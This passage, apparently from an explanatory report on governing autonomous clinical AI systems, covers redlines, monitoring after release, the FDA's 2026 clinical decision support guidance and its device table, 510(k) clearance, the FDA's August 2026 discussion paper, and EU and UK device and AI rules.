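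**Limits on permitted actions** reduce *h*, and usually *b* as well. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* proposes "redlines", decisions that must stay with humans however capable the AI becomes. These protect patients from failures that no test anticipated. They could also harm patients if an agent turned out to be much safer than doctors at a forbidden task, so a permanent ban needs a moral reason as well as a safety one.

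Rules based on categories have another weakness. The Chamber warns that if a small difference in how a device is described greatly changes the regulatory burden, manufacturers will design around the boundary instead of the risk. There are already signs of this. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by the trade news site MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

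**Continued monitoring** shortens *k*. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A pilot called TEMPO goes further by letting companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

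The trade is reasonable only if the monitoring happens. When the FDA asked for views on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. The industry group AdvaMed was among those urging the agency to use its existing controls, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening".

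Li and colleagues also recommend monitoring throughout a system's life. They describe their framework as a proposal that still needs evaluation. Only 12 of the 58 sources in their review studied agents in the strict sense.

### US rules

In the United States, software meant to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and many devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains them. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, give recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement, and let that professional check the reasons independently.

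Under the guidance, which isn't legally binding, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate. The table applies the guidance to several kinds of software. The last two rows are inferences from the conditions and the 2016 law.

| Software | Treatment under the rules |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments and the reasons for them | Not a device |
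| Recommends one suitable antibiotic for a doctor to consider | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | A device, because there is little time to check the reasons |
| Recommends treatment to a patient | A device, though other FDA policies may still exempt it in practice |
| Orders the treatment itself | A device, because it replaces the professional's decision |
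| Books appointments or handles billing | Usually not a device |

Lawyers disagree about how much changed in January. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes the changes as a move towards deregulation and says the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Levy Friedman says the agency's treatment of software that counts as a device hasn't changed. Both can be right, since the FDA relaxed its policy on what it will review without changing the review itself. Goodman and Morgan expect that tools for taking a patient's history, for example, could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

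Even a device may not need a clinical trial. According to the American Hospital Association, more than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*). The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which it can often do without new trials in patients.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but MedTech Dive reports that none uses generative AI. That means no agent built on a language model has passed FDA review. Doctronic's software deals directly with patients and is meant to issue renewals itself, so it appears to count as a device under the guidance, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. MedTech Dive also reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's remit.

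In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that may lead to new rules. It covers agents and proposes assessing a generative AI device's competency before the device reaches patients. It ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The paper isn't binding, and the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. The lawyers writing for Mondaq think the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

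### EU and UK rules

The European Union regulates medical AI through two main laws. The Medical Device Regulation generally requires software that informs diagnosis or treatment to undergo a clinical evaluation and a review by an independent body before sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good training data and human oversight.

The EU has postponed those additional duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for some other systems. The device rules still apply in the meantime, but they don't include specific tests for a system that takes a long series of actions.

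The UK has no general AI law. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, and manufacturers can declare their own products compliant if they are in the lowest risk class. In 2025, that class included some software that would need independent review in the EU. In England, NHS organisations must also assess the clinical risks of a health IT system before they deploy it, and this requirement covers some administrative agents that aren't medical devices.

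In both places, whether the device rules apply to a product depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. A general-purpose assistant sold with no medical claims may fall outside them, even if thousands of people ask it whether their chest pain is an emergency.
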